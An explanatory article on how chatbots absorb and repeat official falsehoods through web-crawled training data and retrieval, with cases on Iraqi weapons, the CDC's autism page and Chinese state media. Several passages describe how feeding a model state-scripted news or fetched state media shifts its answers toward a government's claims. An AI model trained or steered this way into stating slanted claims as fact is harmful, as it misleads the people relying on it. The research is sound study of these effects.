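# How chatbots absorb and repeat official falsehoods, and why errors in training data are hard to correct

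## How a chatbot comes to state a fact

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models to generate their answers. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from writing on the web, including government press releases, reports from state-run news outlets, and newspaper stories that pass on what an official said. Some of this writing is false, and some was later corrected or withdrawn by its publisher. A chatbot can repeat such statements long afterwards, in different words and without naming the body that issued them.

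To follow how a chatbot comes to state a fact, suppose that an explosion at a factory killed four people, but a ministry claimed there were no casualties and forty news sites reported, "The ministry said no one was hurt."

### From web pages to a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is typically a word or part of a word (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, called the training corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the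 weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the result a base model and describes it as generally not yet fit for practical use.

Much of the corpus usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that copies web pages and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the one for August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). More than 80% of the training tokens of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from filtered Common Crawl text, and a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 models from 2019 to 2023 used the same kind of text. Official writing gets into the crawl easily. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists europa.eu, the European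 Union's domain, among the most frequent in the crawl, alongside Wikipedia and eBay, whereas pages behind a login, and so a lot of social media, are missing.

Raw crawl data is full of menus, adverts and gibberish, so developers filter it. Penedo and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, documented each step for their English corpus, FineWeb. They took 96 crawls, extracted the main text of each page, removed adult sites with a blocklist, and kept pages that a language classifier scored as English with at least 0.65 confidence. They then applied rules for text quality and repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates and applying a few similar rules reduced this to 15 trillion.

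How often the ministry's sentence appears in the training data depends partly on how duplicates are removed. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls at once, which left only 4 trillion tokens and produced models little better than before. Treating each crawl separately worked better, so they built FineWeb that way. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus again with each crawl that captures it. Within one crawl, the method merges documents that are at least about 75% alike, so exact reprints of the press release are reduced to a single copy. But if forty news stories each included the sentence alongside different reporting, most of them would remain.

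Corpora in other languages also come from Common Crawl. About 40% of its documents passed FineWeb's test for English, and the other 60% became the starting point for *FineWeb2* (2025), FineWeb's multilingual successor. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) merged two earlier collections, both from Common Crawl, into 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. It discarded pages on a blocklist of harmful sites, pages with too many short lines or repeated words, and pages whose wording was badly predicted by a simple statistical model trained on Wikipedia. That last filter tests style, so a ministry's press release, in clean and formal prose, should pass it easily. Neither FineWeb nor CulturaX has any step that compares a page's claims with the facts.

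Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Most companies keep their methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything for its Olmo 3 models, down to the individual documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. The model is trained further on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to scores for the model's own answers. For the version with 32 billion weights, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Post-training mainly affects how the model responds, such as whether it answers directly, follows instructions or admits doubt. The model learned most of what it can state about the world before post-training began.

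### Likely text and true text

Pretraining has a precise goal, and truth is no part of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the standard objective as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], averaged over texts x from the corpus,

where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. Training lowers L. The lowest possible value comes when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, whatever the corpus contains.

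Suppose ten passages in the corpus describe the factory explosion in the same opening words. Nine continue with "no one was hurt", and one, from a later inquiry, continues with "four people died". A model that gives the false continuation a probability of 0.9 and the true one 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are reversed, the penalty rises to about 2.08. Training therefore adjusts the model's weights toward the first set of probabilities. Real corpora are less uniform, and a model can learn that inquiry reports and press releases continue differently, but the formula gives the inquiry no extra weight for being right.

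Kalai and colleagues mostly study another kind of error, the invented detail. They prove that a base model will make mistakes even when its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The ministry's sentence, by contrast, is common, and the model reproduces it because it learned well. Kalai and colleagues describe this case with the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out" and consider it too obvious to need a proof.

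Such an error is usually called an imitative falsehood, a term from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) for a false answer that the model's training text makes highly likely. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and superstition, and tested the models of the time on them. The best, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror.

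The low score seems to come from the content of the questions rather than from odd phrasing that happened to confuse GPT-3. Phrasing was a possible cause because Lin and colleagues had tested many of the questions on that model and thrown out those it reliably got right. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia question of the same form, and larger models did better on those. On the original questions, scores also fell as models got larger in a separate family that had not been used to choose the questions.

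Those scores are out of date. Post-training has since made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note. It is less clear whether it also corrects less widely known errors. Many people who write or grade training examples know that broken mirrors do not bring bad luck, but to train a model not to repeat the ministry's claim, someone in the process would have to know about the four deaths.

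### Two routes to an answer

Someone now asks a chatbot whether the factory explosion hurt anyone. The false claim can reach the answer by two routes.

On the first route, the answer comes from the model's weights. The forty news stories were in the training corpus, and pretraining adjusted the weights to make their wording more probable. When asked the question, the model produces that wording or a paraphrase of it, without needing a document at that point. This route can't supply facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines as the date when data collection stopped.

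In practice the cutoff is blurred. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of some 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's version each model predicted best. They called that month the model's effective cutoff. For RedPajama, a family of open models, it fell in 2019, although the training corpus included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. They found that new crawls contain a good deal of old text and that filters for removing duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. A corpus collected after the ministry corrected its page could therefore still contain many copies of the first version. A model's own statement of its cutoff is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models with questions about dated events, found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023.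 OpenAI declared a cutoff in mid-2024, and the model itself gave September 2021.

The second route is retrieval. The chatbot's software searches the web or a document store and adds the text of one or more pages to the model's input, along with the question. The model then continues from all of that text. If one of the pages is the old press release, "no one was hurt" can appear in the answer even if the training corpus contained nothing about the explosion.

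Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, compared the two routes in four open models. They gave each model a one-sentence document and asked for the capital of France, with the instruction to follow a relevant document even if it conflicted with what the model had learned. The models answered "Tokyo" when the document named Tokyo as the capital, and "Paris", from their weights, when the document was about snow on the hills. The same pattern held for more than a hundred facts, with few exceptions. The instruction contributed to this result, and a chatbot without it may settle such a conflict differently. But the experiment shows that a single supplied sentence can override a fact that appeared many times in the training data. This effect has political consequences on contested subjects. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*,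 found that fetching a country's state media moved answers about territorial disputes toward that country's claims.

How quickly an answer can be corrected depends on whether it came from retrieval or from the model's weights. Suppose the ministry admits the four deaths and rewrites its page. The next search that fetches the new version gives the model the true figure, perhaps within a day, though the forty news stories may still carry the old one. The weights change only with more training, and a full run is slow. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model, about 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The largest commercial models take far more. A developer can also give a finished model a short course of extra training, but whether that removes a learned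 claim is a difficult question. Even a complete retraining does not guarantee the correction, because Common Crawl never alters an archive once it has written it, so the next corpus may still include the page as it stood before the admission.

### Why the claim loses its author

If a ministry falsely says that no one was hurt, the sentence "The ministry said no one was hurt" is still true, and a reader can discount the claim because the sentence names its source. A chatbot's answer often leaves out the ministry and states as fact that no one was hurt.

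This is partly because of how weights store what a model learns. Each document shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and each weight carries the mixed effect of a great many documents, so the weights contain no list of sentences with their sources. Olmo 3's larger model, for example, has 32 billion weights and learned from about 5.5 trillion tokens, or some 170 per weight. A model can still reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared often enough in the training data, including the attribution if that was part of the repeated wording. But if some of the forty sites shortened the story to "no one was hurt in the explosion", the shorter form is just as good a continuation, and the training objective doesn't reward the model for adding who said so.

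*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to standard pretraining, which does nothing to link what a model learns to its sources. The researchers generated 100,000 documents about fictitious people, attached an identifier to each one during further pretraining, and then trained the model to give the right identifier with its answer. It learned to do so reasonably well, even for documents not used in the question-and-answer stage. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and research papers. It started from the observation that an ordinary model can answer correctly and still make up its citation, so a reference that a chatbot gives from memory is poor evidence of where the claim came from.

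Asking the model for its source reveals little more. In the experiment with the capital of France, Afendulev and colleagues followed each answer with a question about its source, and the models replied "context" for the supplied document or "knowledge" for what they had learned. The reply depended on internal values that the model had computed while answering. Deleting or swapping the document afterwards never changed the reply. But when the researchers copied in the values from another run that had given the same answer from a different source, the reply matched the other run's source every time. So a model does keep some record of where its answer came from, at least in this simple setting, but the reply "knowledge" does not distinguish between the ministry, the inquiry and the forty news sites.

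Retrieval preserves more information about the source. The software tracks which pages it fetched and can link to them, so a reader can open the press release and see who issued it. But Khalifa and colleagues point out that the model may not have relied on the page it cites. When a model answers from its weights, the reader has no such link. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," says Brandon Stewart, a Princeton sociologist who studies state media in training data, in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

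Outsiders can sometimes trace an answer to the text behind it if the developer has published the training corpus. The Allen Institute's tool for this, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word, so it misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on pieces of computer code with renamed variables. The tool was much worse than a rival method at finding the original of any passage longer than 15 tokens, because each changed name broke the match. The same problem arises when an answer turns "no one was hurt" into "there were no casualties", and most commercial chatbots have no public corpus to search.

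## What counts as an official falsehood

An official falsehood is a false statement that a public body issues, or that the press publishes on that body's authority, such as a ministry's false claim that no one was hurt. A public body means a ministry, agency, court or legislature, or a person speaking for one, though people sometimes dispute whether a particular broadcaster counts. When a newspaper accurately reports what the ministry said, only the ministry's claim is the official falsehood.

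A statement is false if it is contrary to the facts at the time it describes, judged by the best evidence now available, regardless of what the speaker believed. The minister may have known about the four deaths and lied, or an aide may have misread the hospital's report, but a model learns the same sentence either way. Even a misprint in a published EU regulation can qualify. Intent matters when assigning blame or guessing whether the ministry will make another false statement, but it is hard to prove, and a definition that required it would leave many cases undecided for years.

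The factory explosion can illustrate the neighbouring notions.

| Kind of statement | Example | Official falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The minister knows of the deaths and denies them | Yes |
| Honest error | An aide misreads the hospital's report | Yes |
| Superseded statement | "Two people have died", true on Monday; two more die on Tuesday | No |
| Contested classification | "It was an accident", when the dispute is over whether neglect rules out that word | No, though a factual claim behind it may be false |
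| Slanted selection | "No employees died", when the four dead were contractors | No |
| Propaganda | A campaign to persuade people that the ministry keeps factories safe | Depends on each statement in it |

A superseded statement should be given with its date, but a false one has to be corrected. A chatbot can still turn a superseded statement into a false one by omitting the date. For example, if it gives Monday's outdated death toll on Friday without the date, its answer is false even though its source was right.

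Propaganda usually means communication designed to shape opinion for a government or a cause. The word describes a purpose, so propaganda can consist entirely of true statements. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) study news that the Chinese government scripted or selected. Academics would broadly call this propaganda, but the paper uses "state-coordinated media" because people also use "propaganda" as a "political cudgel" against media they oppose. Researchers can test whether a newspaper article is state-coordinated, for example by tracing it back to a government script, without first deciding whether the article is true or its purpose bad.

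### How a free press comes to print them

A government that controls the press can order newspapers to run a story. Where the government lacks that control, official falsehoods get into print mostly through routine reporting. Reporters need news every day, and officials supply it on schedule, in quotable form, and with an authority that editors tend to accept. In many countries the law also protects a newspaper that accurately reports an official statement, even if the statement later proves false. In *Reporters and Officials* (1973), the political scientist Leon Sigal counted the sources in front-page stories in the New York Times and the Washington Post and found that roughly three-quarters were officials, American or foreign.

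Lance Bennett, another political scientist, proposed a more specific account in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990). He argued that journalists "index" their coverage to the range of views among officials and legislators. The news includes critics of a policy when leading politicians disagree about it, but criticism from outside government mostly drops out when they agree, even if much of the public shares it. Bennett's evidence was the New York Times's mid-1980s coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Opposing opinion in the newspaper rose and fell with opposition in Congress. It faded in 1986, when Congress dropped its opposition, although polls still showed that most Americans were against the funding.

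If Bennett is right, an official falsehood is most likely to go unchallenged when no prominent politician has a reason to challenge it. Even without censorship, newspapers then contain few sentences disputing it, and so does a corpus made from them.

The main objection is that reporters are more independent than this. In *When News Norms Collide, Follow the Lead*, Scott Althaus (2003) studied American evening news during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 and found that journalists often aired criticism from outside the debate in Washington. Foreign governments, outside experts and events can all bring in views that domestic politicians don't hold.

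### Iraqi weapons, 2002–03

Coverage before the invasion of Iraq gives some support to both Bennett and his critics. In August 2002 the American vice president, Dick Cheney, told veterans that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction" (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons). In October, Congress authorised the use of force, with the support of leading Democrats. In *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino analysed all 1,434 stories about Iraq on the evening news of the three big American networks in the eight months before the invasion. They found that the networks quoted Bush administration officials most often and gave hardly any time to antiwar groups or to Democrats who opposed the war. The networks did often report opposition from abroad, but it came largely from other governments, especially Iraqi and French officials.

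After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Soldiers did find chemical shells from before 1991, many of them corroded, but not the active programmes that officials had described, so the central claim was false.

It is harder to say whether the claim was a lie, but the definition covers it either way. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgments in the intelligence agencies' October 2002 estimate were overstated or unsupported. In 2008 it found that officials' public statements about an Iraqi nuclear programme had generally matched what the agencies told them, but had left out substantial disagreement among those agencies. On that account, the officials passed on an error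 and hid how doubtful it was. Others think the officials knew the claim was false.

In May 2004 The New York Times published an editors' note about its own part in this, "The Times and Iraq", which called some of the paper's coverage "not as rigorous as it should have been". One example was a front-page story from September 2002 about aluminium tubes, which American officials believed Iraq wanted for making nuclear fuel. Within days the paper's reporters learned that intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes, but these doubts appeared deep in an article on page A13. The editors also admitted that the paper had sometimes buried follow-up stories questioning earlier claims, and in some cases had never run any. A training corpus made from the paper would contain many confident stories, a few doubtful paragraphs and, if it runs past May 2004, the editors' note.

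### A model whose newspapers end in March 2003

Suppose a model is trained only on newspapers published up to the invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003. If it is asked whether Iraq has weapons of mass destruction and answers "Yes," has it made an error?

A chatbot that answers "yes" has not made an error by the standard of its training. The objective rewarded it for matching the newspapers in its training data, and most of them would probably lead it to say "yes".

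By the standard of truth, a model whose training data ends in March 2003 is wrong if it says that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group didn't publish its findings until 2004, but the claim was already false in 2003. If the same model says that George W. Bush is president, the answer is only outdated, and adding "as of March 2003" makes it correct. Adding that date to the claim about Iraq doesn't help, because Iraq didn't have the weapons then either. The model could correct that answer by attributing the claim to the American government, which did make it.

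A careful reader of the same newspapers could reasonably have concluded that Iraq probably had such weapons, but that inspectors had found none. That conclusion favoured the wrong answer, but certainty would have gone beyond the evidence even in March 2003. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002. In February their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they had found no such weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Newspapers covered both statements. But Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed earlier inspectors, and some governments that opposed the war suspected it of keeping some.

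A person who relies on the chatbot needs the truth, and the model fails by that standard even though its design isn't at fault. Judging the model by the evidence available at the time is more useful to a developer, because it identifies the errors that better training might have prevented. A model trained on text from 2003 couldn't learn what investigators found in 2004, but it could learn to give ElBaradei's report more weight than its share of the press coverage.

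The ChronoGPT models, described in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu, 2025), come close to this one. There is a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by the end of that year. The researchers built them to test financial forecasts, where a model already trained on text about later events would seem more accurate than it is. The 2002 version's training text ends less than three months before the invasion. The model is small by current standards and its training text is not limited to newspapers, so its answer about Iraq would only roughly reflect what it learned from the press of the time.

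### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Officials claimed more about Iraq than their evidence supported. In November 2025, by contrast, the American health department officially endorsed a claim that contradicted a large body of published research.

Until 19 November, the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, said that studies had shown "no link" between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The new version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not evidence-based" because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary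 and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he personally ordered the change, according to KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism*. A spokesman for his department told Axios (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

Not everything on the page is false, so the definition has to apply to individual sentences. The claim that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" is close to unfalsifiable. As David Mandell, an autism researcher at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told KFF Health News, science cannot prove a negative, and more than 25 large studies have found no link. No study has ruled out breakfast as a cause of autism either, so the sentence is literally defensible but badly misleading.

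The CDC states on its page that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. That is false unless "evidence-based" means "proved beyond any possible doubt", a test that almost nothing in medicine would pass. The agency's strongest argument is that official reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Those reviews are real, and researchers have not tested every vaccine separately. But the agency also asserts that no studies support the claim that the seven infant vaccines do not cause autism. In 2013 Frank DeStefano and colleagues, two of them at the CDC, compared children with and without autism and found no association between autism and the total number of antigens, the substances that provoke an immune response, in the vaccines the children had received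 by age two. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the agency reports on the page that reviewers found strong evidence of no association, but then tries to discount that evidence.

The charge that authorities ignored contrary studies conflicts with other passages on the same page. According to one, the 2012 reviewers found a study reporting an association but discounted it because it relied on a passive reporting system and had no unvaccinated comparison group. According to another, the 2014 reviewers examined a study of the hepatitis B vaccine and judged the evidence insufficient. When KFF Health News asked the department for a specific study showing a link, its spokesman did not reply.

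The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed at the top of the page, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remains because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. Text extracted from the page therefore contains the true claim as a heading, several paragraphs disputing it, and a final note that the heading is there for political reasons.

The dispute also shows why Waight and colleagues were wary of the word "propaganda". Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told KFF Health News that Kennedy had turned the CDC into "an organ of anti-vaccine propaganda". On its new page, the CDC makes nearly the same charge against the agency as it was before, saying it spread its earlier claim "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". Only the evidence about vaccines can settle which side was right about autism.

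The agency edited the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. In the new version, the agency still says the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*). In August President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*).

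No published test appears to have measured how the changed page affects chatbots' answers. Two related studies had different results. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 178 people in Spain on 28 statements about autism, some true and some myths, and the models endorsed the myths more often than the people did. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven vaccine myths, even when the question was posed as if by a believer. The second result is more relevant to vaccines, but all three models came out before November 2025, so they could not have been trained on the new page. A proper test would use newer models, or let a chatbot fetch the page and check which half of it appears in the answer.

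### "China is a democracy"

Some official statements look false, but whether they are depends on how a word is defined. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an openly downloadable model, and trained it further on news scripted by the Chinese government. They asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Before this training, it answered that "China is an autocratic country". Afterwards, it answered that "China is a democratic country" and that the socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy", as translated in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. A version trained on other state-controlled news that the government had not scripted called China a hybrid.

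The second answer is false if a democracy is a country where voters can remove the government in competitive elections. But the Chinese government uses "people's democracy" to mean roughly that the Communist Party governs on behalf of the people, which doesn't require competitive elections. The answer is therefore a contested classification, though the underlying facts are much less open to argument. If an official claimed that Chinese voters choose their national leaders in competitive elections, that would be an official falsehood under any definition of democracy.

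Picking whichever label seems fairer doesn't solve the problem for a chatbot. Most people who ask in English probably have competitive elections in mind, so the bare answer "China is a democratic country" would leave them with a false belief. An answer that explains how China chooses its leaders, and then which definitions of democracy that meets, would avoid this. Waight and colleagues did not need to settle the matter, because they measured whether one answer was more favourable to the government than another. A more favourable answer may be false, or it may just be worded more kindly.

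### A true count that misleads

Suppose the ministry announces that no employees died in the explosion. All four of the dead were contractors, so the statement is true and therefore not an official falsehood. It still misleads, because people reasonably assume that a ministry reporting deaths would mention any others.

Such a statement can become false when it is shortened. A newspaper short of space prints "no one died". The ministry never said that, so the error is the newspaper's, but the claim appears to have the ministry's authority. A chatbot can make the same cut when it summarises the original statement. Checking the ministry's sentence against the facts would not catch the problem, because the sentence is true. Checkers also have to consider what a reader would conclude from it, which requires knowing about the contractors.

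### Trusting and distrusting officials

These cases show that two simple rules don't work. One is to trust official sources. A developer who put the CDC on a list of reliable websites in 2024 would have had good reasons, but the same list would have let in the agency's new page on autism and vaccines in November 2025. The rule also doesn't help when official sources disagree, as the American government and the UN's inspectors did in March 2003. CBS News reported that other health agency pages about autism and vaccines were still unchanged the day after the CDC changed its page.

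A rule of distrusting official sources would be no better. It would have excluded the CDC's earlier page, which was right, and the findings of the Iraq Survey Group and the Senate committee, which are the best evidence that earlier officials were wrong. Such distrust can also lead people to reject a true official statement because a later, false one contradicts it. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) describes how people online treat a change in official guidance as proof that the previous statements were "lies".

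Judging an institution as a whole is also little help in deciding whether to believe a given page. In an exchange collected in *@GrokSet* (2026), a user asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whether the CDC is a reliable source. Grok replied that the agency has a strong track record but "is not flawless", which is a fair description of many institutions.

How far to believe an official statement depends on what the same officials would have said if the facts had been different. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an explosion killed someone and that it didn't. Suppose also that a ministry would deny any deaths 95% of the time if no one had died, and 60% of the time if people had. Its denial then multiplies the odds that no one died by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability from 50% to only 61%. If the ministry would admit deaths 40% of the time when people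 had died and 1% of the time when no one had, an admission multiplies the odds that people died by 40. That raises the probability from 50% to about 98%, so a single trust score for the ministry could not capture both results.

If all forty news sites merely repeat the ministry's denial, they add no evidence, and the probability that no one died stays at 61%. A reader who mistook them for forty independent witnesses, each as reliable as the ministry, would put the odds at nearly 100 million to one in favor of no one having died.

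## How state-shaped text gets into training data

Two research teams have measured how much text shaped by governments is in open training corpora. Li and colleagues searched for the web addresses of state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, funds or controls. Waight and colleagues searched for the wording of Chinese state-coordinated articles, whichever website it appeared on. Neither team counted falsehoods. State media includes the BBC as well as RT, the Russian government's international news channel, and even controlled outlets print a lot that is true.

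### State outlets in the web crawl

Li and colleagues began with State Media Monitor, a database that rates state outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They had a language model suggest web addresses for each outlet's newspapers and channels, checked the suggestions by hand, and ended up with 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb, which covers English pages crawled from 2013 to 2025, and from FineWeb2, which covers other languages up to 2024. After excluding countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, including about 79 million in English.

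State media made up 0.36% of pages in the English crawl in 2013, rose to about 0.6% in early 2017 and fell to 0.19% in 2025. Its share of news pages would be more informative, since most web pages have nothing to do with news, but Li and colleagues did not calculate it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge the political leaning of documents sampled from four open pretraining corpora, and found that on average only 5.4% leaned left or right. State media could therefore be a noticeable part of the political text in a corpus even if it is a negligible part of the whole. Dividing state media's share of pages by that 5.4% wouldn't give the exact proportion, because state outlets also cover sport, and the paper put politically neutral reports in the same category as recipes and product pages.

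The share is far higher in some languages with little text on the web.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
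| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

FineWeb2 has only about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, a language of north-western China. Articles from state outlets make up 17.8% of them, or roughly 30,000 pages, which one busy news site could publish in a few years. State outlets' articles are a much smaller fraction of the corpus's 636 million Chinese pages.

The remaining state media pages in a language are not always independent. About two-fifths of the Uyghur ones, for example, have no rating. The Uyghur figure also includes more than Chinese government text. Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds, published in Uyghur for many years, and the database now classes its parent agency as controlled.

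### Two shifts towards controlled outlets

The mix of English state media outlets in the crawl changed much more than their combined share of it. Li and colleagues sorted the outlets into controlled ones, which follow a government's editorial line, and independent ones, such as the BBC, which have state funding or state-appointed managers but decide their own coverage. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use the database's 2025 ratings for every year, and those ratings recently reclassified American government broadcasters as controlled. Under the 2022 ratings, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

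Much of the rise came in two bursts. The first came between two consecutive crawls in 2016, when the controlled share went from 36% to 60%. Controlled pages more than doubled, while the number of independent pages held steady. A change in how Common Crawl found pages is a likelier cause than governments doubling their English output in a month, though Li and colleagues don't discuss such a change. Common Crawl's *September 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2016) describes how that crawl, in which the share jumped, began to use site maps, the lists of pages that websites publish for search engines. It could take up to 200,000 new addresses from each of the 5,000 top-ranked sites. The following month, a wider version of the method brought in 2 billion new addresses, according to Common Crawl's *October 2016 crawl archive now available* (2016). A state news agency with a vast archive would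 gain a lot from this, but it is unclear why independent broadcasters, which also have vast archives, gained so little.

The second burst began around the start of 2024. The controlled share rose from about two-thirds in early 2023 to 80% by May 2024 and 91% by March 2025. This time the number of controlled pages changed fairly little, but the number of independent pages fell several-fold. If a crawl has 60 controlled pages and 40 independent ones, and 35 of the independent pages disappear, the controlled share rises from 60% to 92%, although no government has published anything more.

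Li and colleagues attribute the loss to publishers that stopped letting crawlers copy their pages. A website can do this with a file called robots.txt, which states which crawlers may fetch its pages. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research found that the major AI companies' crawlers generally obey. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 news sites that the ratings organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable and 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

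Using archived robots.txt files, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 23% of reputable sites barred an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its GPTBot crawler. By May 2025, the figure was almost 60% for reputable sites but still below 10% for misinformation sites. Some sites also refuse to send pages to a crawler that identifies itself, regardless of what their robots.txt file allows. For two of Anthropic's crawlers, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites did this. The figures and their timing support the claim that reputable publishers withdrew, but the study can't confirm that controlled state outlets stayed open because it sorted sites by accuracy, not ownership.

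Most major news sites block AI crawlers because the leading AI companies don't pay for access, according to FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Computing's *BBC to explore generative AI in journalism* reports that the BBC, an independent state outlet, blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl, arguing that unauthorised copying of its work to train AI was not in the public interest. Governments that want to persuade people have an incentive to keep their text available. As Waight and colleagues point out, state-owned outlets have also escaped much of the financial pressure that pushed other newspapers to charge readers, which is why many are still free to read.

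The 93% figure is for the newest English crawls. Across all of FineWeb's crawls, independent outlets account for about two-fifths of the English state media pages. A model trained on the whole corpus would therefore learn from plenty of BBC reports from 2015, but from far fewer independent reports on events since 2024, at least from state-funded broadcasters.

### Matching the wording of scripted articles

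Li and colleagues' method counts web addresses, so it misses copies posted on other websites, such as a ministry's statement on a property agent's blog. Waight and colleagues compared the text itself. They used two collections totaling about 620,000 articles without duplicates. The larger contained newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed scripts from the Chinese central government. The other came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Chinese leader Xi Jinping's political thought and shows users approved news.

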